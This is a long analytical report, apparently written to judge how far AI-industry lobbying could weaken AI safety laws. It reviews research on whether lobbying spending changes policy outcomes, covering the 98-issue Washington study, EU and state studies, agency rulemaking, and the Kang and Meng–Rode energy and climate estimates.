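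Presidents may prefer fights they expect to win, so part of the apparent effect of their support could be good judgment in choosing fights. Spending may also influence an administration's position, and the models leave out any effect it has that way because they hold the position constant. *Partners in Advocacy*, a *Journal of Politics* article based on the same 98 issues, offers some evidence against a simple version of this idea. It found that officials responded to the overall structure of a conflict and not to the resources of individual lobbying groups. The combined resources of a whole industry could still matter.

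### Lopsided fights

The fights most relevant to induced spending are those in which one side had far more resources than the other, which the researchers defined as a gap of at least one standard deviation on their resource scale. Policy changed on five of the 12 issues where challengers had such an advantage, and on one of the seven where defenders did.

The study concludes that the wealthy side tends to win when resources are unbalanced. That holds for defenders with a large advantage, who kept the status quo six times out of seven, but challengers with a large advantage lost more often than they won. A better test is to compare these lopsided issues with more balanced ones. Organized interests were active on both sides of 80 issues, and policy changed on 32 of those within four years. Without the 19 lopsided issues, policy changed on 26 of the remaining 61, or 43 percent. The rate was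 about the same, 42 percent, when challengers had a large advantage, but only 14 percent when defenders did.

This fits the four-year models, in which resources do more to preserve policy than to change it. But if each of the seven well-defended policies had a 43 percent chance of changing, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance that no more than one changed. Only 19 of the 98 fights were lopsided, too few to show what happens when an industry greatly outspends its opponents, which is the main question about induced spending that supporters can't match.

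### Why a weak correlation can hide an effect

The two sides of a fight usually had similar resources. The correlation between challengers' and defenders' resources was 0.44 among issues on which policy did not change and 0.40 among those on which it did. If the budget ratio x/y in the contest function is close to 1 in most fights, even a large r would have little effect on the results, so it would be hard to tell from them whether resources matter.

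Competition helps to explain why resources match. Groups commit more when a rival has mobilized and when they think they have a chance, so their spending is endogenous. The debate over prescription drug coverage for Medicare patients drew in drug manufacturers, health insurers and the American Medical Association on President Bush's side, and labor unions and consumer groups on the other. Sides with more resources also reported more active opposition, perhaps because they had provoked it. (They may also just have been better informed about who was against them.)

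If supporters of an AI law can match the industry's induced spending, much of the extra money will cancel out, and the study's typical fight is a reasonable guide. Public First did outspend Leading the Future in the 2026 midterms. If supporters can't keep up, the study's weak correlations are little reason for reassurance.

Mixed coalitions weaken the correlations further. Rich groups often work with poor ones, and everyone on a side gets the same result. In the campaign to fund AIDS drugs for people without adequate insurance, drug companies each paid $5,000 towards the lobbying costs and activist groups each paid $500. Both won, so a comparison of individual groups would show no link between money and success even if the campaign had won because of the companies' money. Across the study, the correlation between a group's lobbying spending and its allies' spending was only 0.17.

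This explains why the correlations for individual groups are so low, but not why they stay low when the researchers add up each side's resources. The explanation for that must be matched resources, poor measurement or a weak effect.

Existing policy may also reflect past spending. In Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*, Baumgartner says of the wealthy, "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it." Banks, for example, had secured a student loan system in which they collected fees while the federal government guaranteed repayment, and they only needed to keep it. In a study of attempts to change policy, their success would look like status-quo bias, although money may have helped create that status quo.

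The absence of an AI safety rule may partly reflect the industry's earlier influence, so the model would understate what the industry's money achieved. An enacted rule is a recent defeat for the industry, and the forces that usually keep policy stable might pull policy back towards what the industry wanted. The researchers suggest that policy fluctuates around a balance of power between interests. On that view, a safety law that passed because of unusual public attention is more vulnerable to reversal than an old program. The quick end of the workplace injury rules fits this view, but the change in control of the government is a simpler explanation.

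Some influence happens before an issue exists. The sample included only issues that a lobbyist was already working on, so it could not include a bill that legislators never wrote because they expected an expensive fight. Kimball, Baumgartner and colleagues (2011) point out in *Who Cares About the Lobbying Agenda?* that corporations and trade and professional associations dominate Washington lobbying. A sample of what lobbyists work on will therefore lean towards those groups' concerns. Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016) argue that research on money in politics has largely neglected this early influence. In their account, members of Congress talk about the problems that matter to well-funded groups to show that they deserve support.

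One lobbyist in the 98-issue study described a similar case. A legislator voted the way the lobbyist wanted but refused to press colleagues to do the same, because he was trying to raise money from business, especially technology companies. As Hall and Deardorff would expect, someone looking only at his votes would consider him an ally and miss the effect of the money.

### Do the largest spenders win more often?

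The finding that money has little relation to success seems to conflict with research by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They found that, across 1,779 issues, the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted policy outcomes much better than public opinion did. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) proposes that both findings are right, because Washington is so crowded that only organizations with dozens of lobbyists and a permanent presence can reliably get their way. Gilens and Page studied groups of that kind, while most groups in the 98 fights were smaller.

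The top 100 business organizations accounted for between 37 and 48 percent of all business lobbying expenditure from 1998 to 2012. Membership in this group became more stable over time, and by 2012, 91 percent of its members had also been in it the year before. Entering the top 100 in 2009 required spending about $4.9 million a year, in 2012 dollars. Meta spent $5.9 million in a single quarter of 2026, so if there is a threshold above which lobbying works better, Meta has crossed it.

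A test in *Lobbying and Policy Change* counts against this explanation. *Fortune* magazine used to publish a list of the 25 most powerful lobbying organizations in Washington, based on a survey of insiders. Sides with more of these organizations were no more likely to win (the correlations were −0.03 after two years and −0.02 after four). On 17 issues, organizations from the list were on opposing sides. A reputation for power isn't the same as a large budget, and the list included unions and citizen groups as well as businesses. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that being in the top tier is enough to win when others in that tier are on the opposing side.

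It is even harder to predict how much a dominant company gains from spending another $10 million. If there is a threshold, crossing it matters a great deal, but spending well above it may add little. In that case, the largest AI companies would have gained most of the benefit before any safety law led them to spend more.

### Later work on the same issues

Supporters of AI safety rules are often citizen groups, the researchers' term for organizations that represent a cause rather than an occupation or business. In the 2008 manuscript, business won nine of the 11 issues on which it opposed organized labor. It won nine issues and lost seven against coalitions that paired citizen groups with unions or professional associations.

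*Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying*, by Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, examines how business fared against different opponents on the same 98 issues. According to Brown's summary in The Hill, when business and citizen groups were on opposite sides, business won 24 percent of the time after two years and citizen groups won 56 percent. After four years, each won about 40 percent.

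Those figures show that a side with much less money can compete successfully, since the average citizen group in the study reported spending about $178,000 on lobbying, compared with more than $1 million for the average corporation. They don't show that citizen groups are better lobbyists, because those groups may have been defending existing policy more often, in which case status-quo bias would have helped them. The gap also narrowed, so some early defeats for business did not last.

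Four years is too short to show how long a policy win lasts. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, revisits the same 98 issues to examine whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained ground on citizen groups. The abstract doesn't give the answers.

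## Studies of many issues in the states, in Europe and in agency rulemaking

The 98-issue study mostly covers Congress, but AI laws have also come from state legislatures and the European Union, and agencies often write the details of a law after legislators have voted. Researchers have studied lobbying in all these settings, but most counted organizations or compared documents rather than measuring spending. Their results are therefore better evidence of who tends to win, and where, than of the effect of spending another $10 million.

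### Which side a group takes and how much money it has

Gilens and Page studied 1,779 issues from 1981 to 2002, according to The Journalist's Resource. They found that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence on policy, as Bashir (2015) notes in a critique of their work. Even so, a proposal that the rich supported had only a 45 percent chance of becoming law, according to the Systemic Justice Project (2014).

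Their measure of a group's influence depends on which side the group takes, not on how much it spends, so their result can hold even if total spending has little effect. Sunlight Foundation adds that the most successful groups have good reason to keep spending, to stay at the top and protect what they have won. In that case, some of the link between money and success exists because success leads to spending.

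An AI company that opposed a safety bill will usually still oppose it after it becomes law. Induced spending changes the company's budget but not its position, so even if interest groups' positions strongly affect policy outcomes, that effect can't be converted into an effect per dollar.

*For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy* (McKay 2013) summarizes Amy McKay's 2012 article, which used one of the largest surveys of lobbyists ever conducted to compare organizations' finances with their lobbyists' success. Wealthier groups did not necessarily succeed more. Lobbyists did better if they had more experience in government or lobbied more institutions. McKay accepts that wealthier organizations may have more of both advantages, but argues that this is very different from saying that money buys policy.

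The distinction matters less for induced spending, because a company can use extra money to hire a former committee aide or to lobby the governor's office as well as the legislature. A statistical model that holds experience and the number of institutions lobbied constant leaves these routes out of the estimated effect of money. However, hiring former officials may not help everywhere. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) studied comments on federal agency rules from 2000 to 2016 and found no link between success and the revolving door, the movement of people between government and lobbying.

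### Bills in three state legislatures

Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin require organizations to report which bills they lobby on and which side they take. In *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, Butler and Miller (2022) used these reports to compare lobbying for and against each bill with the bill's outcome. Lobbying predicted the outcome, especially lobbying against a bill.

Butler and Miller also tested how lobbying works. They found no effect on votes in the committees that handle each bill, where an effect should appear if lobbyists win by changing votes. But lobbying strongly predicted which bills made it onto the agenda. This fits Hall and Deardorff's account, in which much of lobbyists' help comes before any vote. Once an AI safety law is in force, its supporters can use the same control of the agenda to stop a repeal bill.

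Butler and Miller's result is a correlation. It would overstate the effect of lobbying if organizations oppose bills that were going to fail anyway, and understate it if they oppose only the bills that look likely to pass. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The experiments found no effect, but they tested the expertise that lobbyists provide, not control of the agenda.

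Whether a bill advances is also a crude measure of success, because opponents often want to change a bill rather than kill it. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* describes "constructive lobbying", in which lobbyists offer information or money to signal that they would support a modified version. If the modified bill passes, a simple count would treat this as a defeat for the original opponents, even if they got most of what they wanted.

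Better records of lobbying positions could help. Colorado's reports distinguish organizations that want to amend a bill from those that oppose it, and New York is considering a bill that would require lobbyists to disclose their positions, according to Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026). *CHORUS*, a newer dataset, combines interest groups' positions from several states.

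### Lobbying camps in the European Union

In the European Union, the European Commission proposes laws, and the Council, which represents national governments, usually adopts them jointly with the elected European Parliament. The political scientist Heike Klüver studied which groups get their way while the Commission is preparing a proposal. In an early paper on 15 issues, Klüver used software to estimate groups' positions from their written submissions, then compared those positions with the Commission's proposal.

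Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen*, found that lobbying success depended on how much information a whole coalition supplied to the EU institutions, not on how much any single group supplied. In a larger study, which combined submissions with an online survey of interest groups, Klüver found that a coalition's combined citizen support and economic power also mattered.

In the contest function, x should therefore be the resources of everyone who wants an AI rule weakened, not one company's budget. Money can pay for more information, but public support is harder to buy, and a lobbying budget does not make an industry more important to the economy. So an extra $10 million from one AI company might change its side's overall strength very little.

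### When business loses

In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) examined what happens after the Commission makes a proposal. They conducted 95 interviews with Commission officials about 70 laws proposed between 2008 and 2010. The officials identified 112 disputed issues and placed each organization's preferred policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The data contain 1,043 positions taken by 461 organizations, and 651 of those positions came from business interests.

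The officials also placed the final outcome (O) and the reversion point (RP), the policy that would apply if no new law passed. An organization with preferred policy x then had a success score of

s = |x − RP| − |x − O|

On one issue, tire and car manufacturers wanted no reduction in the permitted noise from passenger car tires, so their position and the reversion point were both 0. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all such tires, which was placed at 100. The law set limits of 70 to 74 decibels depending on the tire's width, and an official placed this outcome at 75. The manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75, and the environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75.

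Across all issues, 65 percent of citizen groups gained more than five points, compared with 39 percent of business interests. Citizen groups lost more than five points 12 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for business interests. The gap remained after Dür and colleagues controlled for factors such as conflict on the issue and distance from the Commission's position.

| Mean success score | Business | Citizen groups |
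|---|---|---|
| Issues with high conflict between groups | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Issues with low conflict | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Parliament decides jointly with the Council | −2.6 | 30.8 |
| Parliament is only consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

The scoring may understate how well business blocks rules. A company that wants no new rule can never score above zero, because complete success leaves policy unchanged. Thirty-six percent of the business positions were against any new rule. Dür and colleagues' main findings did not change when they left out every organization that took this position, but the raw 39 percent still isn't a fair measure of how often business gets its way.

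They attribute business's losses mainly to how the Commission chooses its proposals. It wants them to pass, so it puts them forward when it expects enough support. Of 125 proposals from 2008, only eight had lapsed or been withdrawn by the time of the study. In the 98 Washington fights, by contrast, most policies stayed the same. By the time an EU business is fighting a formal proposal, it has usually lost its best chance to block it.

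Dür and colleagues had no data on budgets, but their other measures of resources had weak effects. Staff size, which they knew for about half the organizations, made no significant difference. Having more organizations on the same side didn't help either. Technical knowledge helped in some models. These results don't contradict Klüver's, because a long list of allies may add little information or economic power, and she studied an earlier stage.

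The study measures success, which a group can have through luck or because officials already agreed with it. In a later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen conclude more cautiously that business is no more influential than other interests, not that it is less influential.

### What the findings imply for the EU AI Act

The AI Act passed under the procedure that gives Parliament and the Council equal power, and both industry and citizen groups lobbied on it. In the 2008–2010 results, business did worst under those conditions, which suggests that industry could weaken parts of the Act during negotiations but would struggle to stop it.

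Now that the Act is in force, it is the reversion point, meaning that it stays as it is if the EU institutions can't agree on a change. Industry needs the Commission to propose a weaker version or a delay. If the Commission does so, industry could gain the advantage that citizen groups had in the study. Extra lobbying would then matter most before the formal proposal. In a companion study of more than 100 issues, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall likewise describe lobbying as most effective while policy is still being formulated.

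This is an extrapolation, because business in the 2008–2010 sample was mostly defending light regulation, not trying to undo a recent law. Parliament would also have to approve most amendments to the Act. Guidance and technical standards, which determine much of what a company has to do in practice, don't need a parliamentary vote. They look more like the low-conflict issues on which business did well.

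### Comments on agency rules

US federal agencies turn many laws into detailed rules. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, and then issues a final rule that responds to significant comments, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains. Researchers can compare the proposed and final rules to see what changed.

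Yackee and Yackee (2006) analyzed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They measured resources by who commented, and success by whether the final rule moved in the direction those commenters wanted. Only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and they had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

One reason may be that business takes a larger part in rulemaking. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances and found that regulated firms submitted the vast majority of detailed comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Agencies had to answer those comments to satisfy the courts. Firms also dominated informal meetings with officials.

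*Comments that Count* (2026) finds a similar result for letters that public companies sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission about its corporate governance rules. The agency was more likely to cite these companies' letters in its final rules and to make material changes that matched their positions, particularly when the companies asked for changes that favored management.

Agencies can change a rule without weakening it, though. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, but significantly less often when commenters wanted substantive changes.

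### Lobbying the White House budget office

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews significant rules before agencies can publish them. Companies and other groups can ask to meet OMB officials during the review. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined 1,526 final rules that OMB reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups lobbied OMB on only 126 of them.

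Haeder and Yackee compared the draft of each rule that OMB received with the final rule and calculated the percentage of text that differed. The average for the lobbied rules was 18.4 percent. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, so 20 more groups would be associated with about 12 points more. Each additional lobbying firm was associated with 1.9 points more change, and each additional meeting attended only by industry with 2.3 points more.

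Meetings attended only by public interest groups had no statistically significant effect, but this is weak evidence that such meetings don't work. The estimated effect was larger than for industry meetings, at 5.0 points per meeting, with a standard error of 3.3. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −1.4 to 11.4 points, a range that includes zero and all the plausible values for industry meetings (0.6 to 4.0).

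The percentage of changed text also doesn't show whether a rule became stricter or weaker. Haeder and Yackee leave that question to later research, but the Center for Progressive Reform's *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway* treats the results as more evidence that the White House review is fundamentally deregulatory. The center maintains its own database of these meetings and objects to changes that weaken public protections.

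Haeder and Yackee describe their finding as an association that may not be causal. Their model allows for groups choosing which rules to lobby on, and they studied the last stage of review, after the agency had dealt with public comments. Even so, groups may have asked for meetings about rules that were likely to change anyway.

### Decisions that few people watch

In several of these studies, business does better when fewer people are paying attention. In the EU data, business's average score was positive on low-conflict issues and on the 39 issues where no citizen group lobbied. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), a study of 40 US agency rules and 1,444 comments, found that attention from Congress limited interest groups' influence. *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (Sunlight Foundation, 2014) similarly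 observes that the best evidence that spending works comes from narrow benefits, such as tax loopholes, rather than major legislation.

There are several possible reasons. An official who makes a quiet concession risks little public criticism, and presidents in particular don't want voters to associate them with organized interests. The decision may depend on a handful of people instead of hundreds of legislators. Opponents may also be absent. Judge-Lord found in *Public Pressure* that campaigns direct public attention to only a small portion of the policies that agencies make.

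In the contest function, an extra dollar adds more when the industry has spent little so far, so money can have a larger effect where spending is low, even with the same exponent r. If the other side spends almost nothing, even a small budget makes the ratio x/y large. Public attention can raise both budgets and make each extra dollar less effective.

More attention to a dispute does not always help the side with less money. Judge-Lord found in *Policy Influence* that coalitions that mobilized more legislators were more successful in agency rulemaking, but legislators disproportionately sided with coalitions led by business. Supporters of an AI safety rule who draw Congress into a dispute could therefore end up with more opponents.

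### What a count of repeals leaves out

Quiet influence seldom produces a repeal. Haeder and Yackee describe a Food and Drug Administration rule on ozone-depleting substances in inhalers. Drug companies lobbied during OMB's review, and one group asked for more time for a widely used asthma drug. The final rule took effect a year later for that drug. In another case, a mandatory program for scheduling Social Security hearings became a three-year pilot after the judges' union met with OMB officials. Neither change would appear in a count of repeals.

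The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes that an extended compliance deadline can benefit companies even if a court later rules that the agency acted unlawfully. An agency could also weaken an AI safety law without repealing it by narrowing the definition of an incident that companies must report. The public would then learn about fewer incidents.

Suppose, as an invented example, that induced spending raises the chance of repeal over ten years by one percentage point, and that a repeal would on average come halfway through the period. The expected loss is 1 percent of five years, or 0.05 years of protection. If the same spending also raises the chance of a two-year delay by ten percentage points, that adds 0.2 years to the expected loss. A study that counted only repeals would miss four fifths of the total.

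### Whether opposing change pays better than seeking it

The two clearest comparisons reached different results. Butler and Miller found that lobbying against a bill was more effective than lobbying for one in state legislatures, where bills can stall before a final vote. Dür and colleagues found that supporters of change did better in the EU, because the Commission had already chosen proposals that were likely to pass.

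| Study | Does opposing change pay better? |
|---|---|
| Gilens and Page | Probably, since even proposals that the rich supported failed more often than they passed |
| McKay | No clear answer; experience and access to more institutions helped, but wealth alone did not necessarily do so |
| Butler and Miller | Yes, mainly because opponents can keep a bill off the agenda |
| Klüver | No clear answer; the stronger camp tended to win |
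| Dür and colleagues | No, once the Commission had made a proposal; business did better on low-conflict issues |
| Yackee and Yackee | No clear answer; business comments changed rules, whereas other comments did not |
| Haeder and Yackee | No clear answer; more lobbying went with more changes to the text, in an unknown direction |
| *Comments that Count* | Seeking changes to a proposed rule paid off for companies, particularly when the changes favored management |

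## Dollar-based estimates from energy and climate bills

Two studies by economists come closest to measuring how much a given amount of lobbying money changes a proposal's chances. Karam Kang studied energy companies' lobbying on several hundred proposals in Congress, and Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied lobbying on a single climate bill. Their main results are 0.05 and 13 percentage points, respectively, but the amounts of money involved differ even more, so the results may conflict less than they appear to.

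### 538 energy policies in one Congress

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, covers the Congress of 2007–2008. Members often drop a provision from one bill and add it to another, so Kang tracked provisions instead of bills. For example, an extension of a solar energy tax credit failed as part of an energy bill but became law as part of the financial industry bailout. Kang used software to find bill sections with nearly identical wording, then combined sections that dealt with the same issue and affected the same industries in the same way, which produced 538 policies in 445 bills. Congress enacted 45 of the policies, or 8.4 percent, and more than 70 percent never reached the floor of either chamber.

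The study covers lobbying by four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy. They include 42 large companies and trade associations, which spent $401 million on federal lobbying in those two years. Disclosure reports don't divide this money by issue, so Kang multiplied each organization's total by the share of the bills it lobbied on that concerned energy, which gives an estimate of about $207 million for energy policies. The study excludes environmental groups because they spent only $35 million on all issues.

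When all four coalitions lobbied on a policy, it became law 23 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for the other policies. Because coalitions choose which policies to lobby on, Kang built a model to separate the effect of lobbying from that choice.

### How the model works

Each policy has some probability π of becoming law if nobody lobbies. Every coalition knows this probability and knows what the policy is worth to itself and to the others. It decides whether to lobby at all, which costs a fixed $5,000, and then how much more to spend. If one coalition spends s_f for the policy and another spends s_a against it, the probability of enactment becomes

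p = (π + β_f s_f^γ) / (1 + β_f s_f^γ + β_a s_a^γ)

In this version of the contest function, a side that spends nothing can still win. β_f and β_a measure how effective supporters' and opponents' money is, and γ measures how quickly returns diminish. If several coalitions are on the same side, each adds its own term.

Nobody can observe π, the value of a policy to a coalition, or the amount that each coalition spent on it. Kang infers them by assuming that a coalition keeps spending until one more dollar would add only one dollar to its expected gain. Kang then searches for the parameters that best reproduce which policies became law, which coalitions lobbied on each one, and each coalition's total spending. A policy that every coalition lobbied on probably had a good chance of becoming law to begin with, so Kang can use the model to explain its success without attributing it to lobbying.

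Kang estimates γ at 0.29, which means that doubling a budget increases its effect by only about 22 percent. The estimate of β_a is about 24 times that of β_f. Putting these estimates into the formula gives the following changes for a policy with an even chance of enactment, if only one coalition lobbies:

| Spending | Coalition opposes the policy | Coalition supports the policy |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | −0.60 points | +0.02 points |
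| $10 million | −0.84 points | +0.04 points |
| $100 million | −1.60 points | +0.07 points |

The last row is far outside the range of the data. The coal coalition, the biggest spender on energy policies, spent an average of $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on.

The first dollars spent account for most of the effect. An opponent that raises its budget from $10 million to $20 million gains only another 0.18 points. In the contest function, that corresponds to an exponent r of about 0.01, far below the lowest value in the earlier worked example (0.2).

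### What the figure of 0.05 measures

The introduction to *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment but very valuable* (Kang 2015), a summary for a London School of Economics blog, gives the effect of lobbying as a "0.05 percent greater chance" that a desired policy becomes law, but the body gives it as 0.05 percentage points. The paper it summarizes confirms that the unit is percentage points, with an estimate of 0.054 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.021 to 0.415. For a policy with an 8.4 percent chance of becoming law, a relative increase of 0.05 percent would be about one-thirteenth of that estimate.

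The 0.054 is the average size of the change in a policy's probability of passing, over the 460 policies on which at least one coalition lobbied. Kang calculated each change by subtracting the probability with no lobbying from the probability with all the lobbying that occurred, then ignored the sign. The average therefore includes policies that lobbying made less likely to pass, so "greater chance" is misleading too.

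The effect corresponds to the $207 million that the four coalitions spent on energy policies, or about $450,000 per policy. The blog article also mentions the more than $3 billion that interest groups spend on federal lobbying each year and the $160 million that major oil companies spent over the period, but dividing the effect by either amount would give a meaningless rate.

Lobbying by supporters and opponents partly cancels out. On the 167 policies that had lobbying on both sides, supporters raised the chance of enactment by an average of 0.019 points and opponents lowered it by 0.099. Kang calculates that about 20 percent of the two sides' combined effect cancelled out. That is too little to explain the small average effect, which is mostly due to the weak effect of each side's money.

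Kang also reports that, in the model, a group spending $3 million could change a policy's chances by at most 1.2 percentage points if nobody else lobbied. That maximum applies to a group opposing a policy that would otherwise be certain to pass. If the policy had an 8.4 percent chance of passing, the same spending would lower that chance by 0.1 percentage points.

### How a tiny effect can pay

Kang estimates that lobbying returned between 137 and 152 percent on average, depending on the coalition. For example, an average policy was worth about $802 million to the coal coalition, so a change of 0.09 percentage points in its chance of enactment was worth around $720,000. The coalition spent $292,000, which leaves a profit of about $430,000, consistent with Kang's estimate of a 146 percent return for coal.

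Any model that assumes the last dollar only breaks even and has sharply diminishing returns would show large average profits, so the high return is not separate evidence that lobbying works. With γ at 0.29, the average dollar has to earn about $3.50 (1/γ), before subtracting the fixed cost of starting to lobby.

The policy values also come from the model, although Kang offers one check on them. For 27 policies, the bills stated how much the government could spend on private companies, and the average was $736 million. Most of these policies concerned renewable energy, and the model's average estimate for a policy that directly affected the renewable coalition is $770 million. The two figures are close, but government spending on an industry isn't the same as profit for it.

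Returns this high are another case of Tullock's puzzle. Kang suggests that something, such as the difficulty of organizing an industry, restricts access to political influence. The returns would then be available mainly to companies that are already well connected.

### How reliable the small effect is

Kang re-estimated the model under ten sets of assumptions, and the average effect ranged from 0.01 to 0.34 percentage points. All ten estimates are small, so the conclusion that lobbying rarely decided the fate of an energy policy holds under every set. But the highest estimate is 34 times the lowest, which is too imprecise for a conversion rate from spending to probability.

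In one alternative formula, Kang made the outcome depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts. The average effect barely changed, at 0.04 points, but opponents were no longer significantly more effective than supporters. Under that version's estimates, spending $100 million to oppose a policy with an even chance of enactment lowers that chance by about 0.9 points instead of 1.6. The opponents' advantage in the main results may therefore come from the choice of formula rather than from how Congress works.

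The sample is also less informative than its size of 538 policies suggests. The 45 policies that became law all passed in just five bills, including the bailout. Kang treats each policy's fate as independent of the others', but the provisions of one bill pass or fail together. Kang also assumes that a company that lobbied on a bill lobbied on every energy policy in it, so a minor provision in a heavily lobbied bill counts as heavily lobbied. The reported intervals probably understate the true uncertainty.

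The model fits some of the data badly. It predicts that 5.4 percent of policies that no coalition lobbied on would become law, but none of the 78 did. When Kang applied the estimates to policies that Congress considered again in 2009–2010, the predicted enactment rate was 6 percent, but the actual rate was 1.3 percent.

Like the 98-issue study, Kang's estimate leaves out influence over which policies legislators propose. Kang therefore warns that the results don't imply that banning lobbying would leave policy unchanged. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) identifies this kind of influence as one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

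### Estimating what a climate bill was worth to each company

The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House in the summer of 2009 but never passed the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, according to the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC). Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* reports that this was about 14 percent of all federal lobbying in 2009 and 2010.

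Kang had to infer what each policy was worth, whereas Meng and Rode estimated it from financial markets in *The Social Cost of Lobbying Over Climate Policy* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2019). They used a prediction market in which people bet on whether the bill would pass. If a company's shares tended to fall when the odds of passage rose, investors expected the company to lose from the bill.

Suppose an oil refiner is worth $20 billion, and its shares fall by 1 percent relative to the rest of the market whenever the odds of a bill's passage rise by ten percentage points. Going from no chance of passage to certainty would then cost the refiner 10 percent of its value, so its stake in the bill is $2 billion. Other news moves share prices too, so a reliable estimate requires many days on which the odds changed.

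Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, quotes Meng and Rode calling their method a "hands-off" way to identify winners and losers. The method doesn't rely on companies' own statements, which may be strategic. The companies that stood to lose included Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford, while General Electric and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company were among the biggest spenders that stood to gain.

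The method depends on the betting odds being a good measure of what investors believed. It also covers only companies with publicly traded shares.

### From stakes to the effectiveness of lobbying

Meng and Rode then compared each company's stake with its spending on the bill. Companies with more at stake spent more. *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy*, a summary from Meng's research group, emLab, notes that this relationship differed between winners and losers.

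They converted the difference into effectiveness using a model in which companies lobby for their own financial benefit. Such models, including Kang's, typically assume that companies choose the most profitable lobbying budget. Under that assumption, a company that spends more than another with the same stake must expect more from each dollar. Spending patterns can therefore show how effective companies believe their lobbying is, even for a bill that fails.

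By this reasoning, lobbying by the bill's expected losers was more effective than lobbying by its expected winners, and both had diminishing returns. EPIC reports that the bill would have had a 55 percent chance of passing without lobbying. Lobbying reduced this to 42 percent, a fall of 13 percentage points (24 percent in relative terms), even though the expected winners outspent the losers.

The study's $60 billion is an expected cost to society. Earlier research had valued the worldwide climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion in 2018 dollars, and 13 percent of that is about $60 billion. The damage lobbying actually caused was either the full $467 billion, if lobbying was decisive, or nothing, if the bill would have failed anyway.

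An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears on Rode's page at the University of Chicago, estimated a fall in probability of up to 12 percentage points and a social cost of $45 billion. It also estimated that companies' average return on lobbying exceeded 400 percent. The estimated fall hardly changed between versions, so most of the increase in the social cost must have come from valuing the climate damage more highly.

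Companies as a group had far more at stake than they spent. In a separate early paper, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, Meng estimated that the bill would have reduced the total value of listed companies by $150 billion. A 13-point fall in its chance of passing would therefore have been worth almost $20 billion to them. Free-riding helps explain why they didn't spend more.

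Meng and Rode also used their model to examine a version of the bill that gives more free permits to companies that would otherwise lose from it. These companies would have less at stake and so less reason to lobby against the bill. Opposition to a law may therefore depend on who bears its costs as well as on how strict it is.

### Why the 13 points are uncertain

The bill's failure can't confirm the estimate, because bills with a 42 percent chance of passing and bills with a 55 percent chance both fail often. Kang could compare 45 successes with 493 failures, but Meng and Rode had only one outcome, so their 13-point estimate depends heavily on their model of how companies decide what to spend.

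Losers may also have spent differently from winners because they were better organized, better informed about the bill, or already lobbying on related issues. Meng and Rode told Gabbatiss that each of these could explain why opponents were more effective, but that they lacked the data to tell which one did. Which explanation is right matters for predicting another fight. An industry that is already well organized may have this advantage again, but an advantage that depended on other energy bills before Congress may not carry over.

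Meng lists other obstacles to the bill: Senator Ted Kennedy's death, which cost the Democrats their filibuster-proof majority, President Obama's decision to give priority to health care, and the growth of the Tea Party movement. By the summer of 2010, the Democrats were only a few votes short. With a margin that small, lobbying plausibly made a difference, but its effect is hard to separate from everything else that could have changed a few votes.

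Little newer work helps settle the question. *Mathematical Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Utilizing Machine Learning Tools* (2025) simulates climate lobbying. In the simulation, legislators' ideology sets their initial position, and then colleagues, contributions and lobbyists push the undecided ones towards a vote. This describes a possible route from money to votes, but doesn't independently measure what the companies' money achieved. *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the academic evidence is insufficient to judge how much lobbying changes a policy's chances.

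### The implied rates per $100 million

Dividing each study's effect by its spending gives very different rates depending on the method. The two middle rows use Kang's main formula and the 55 percent starting chance used for Waxman-Markey.

| Calculation | Spending | Change in the chance of enactment | Points per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang's average policy, scaled up in a straight line | $0.45 million | 0.054 points, in either direction | 12 |
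| Kang's formula, one opposing coalition | $100 million | −1.8 points | 1.8 |
| Kang's formula, one opposing coalition | $350 million | −2.5 points | 0.7 |
| Meng and Rode, all companies' lobbying | $700 million | −13 points | 1.9 |
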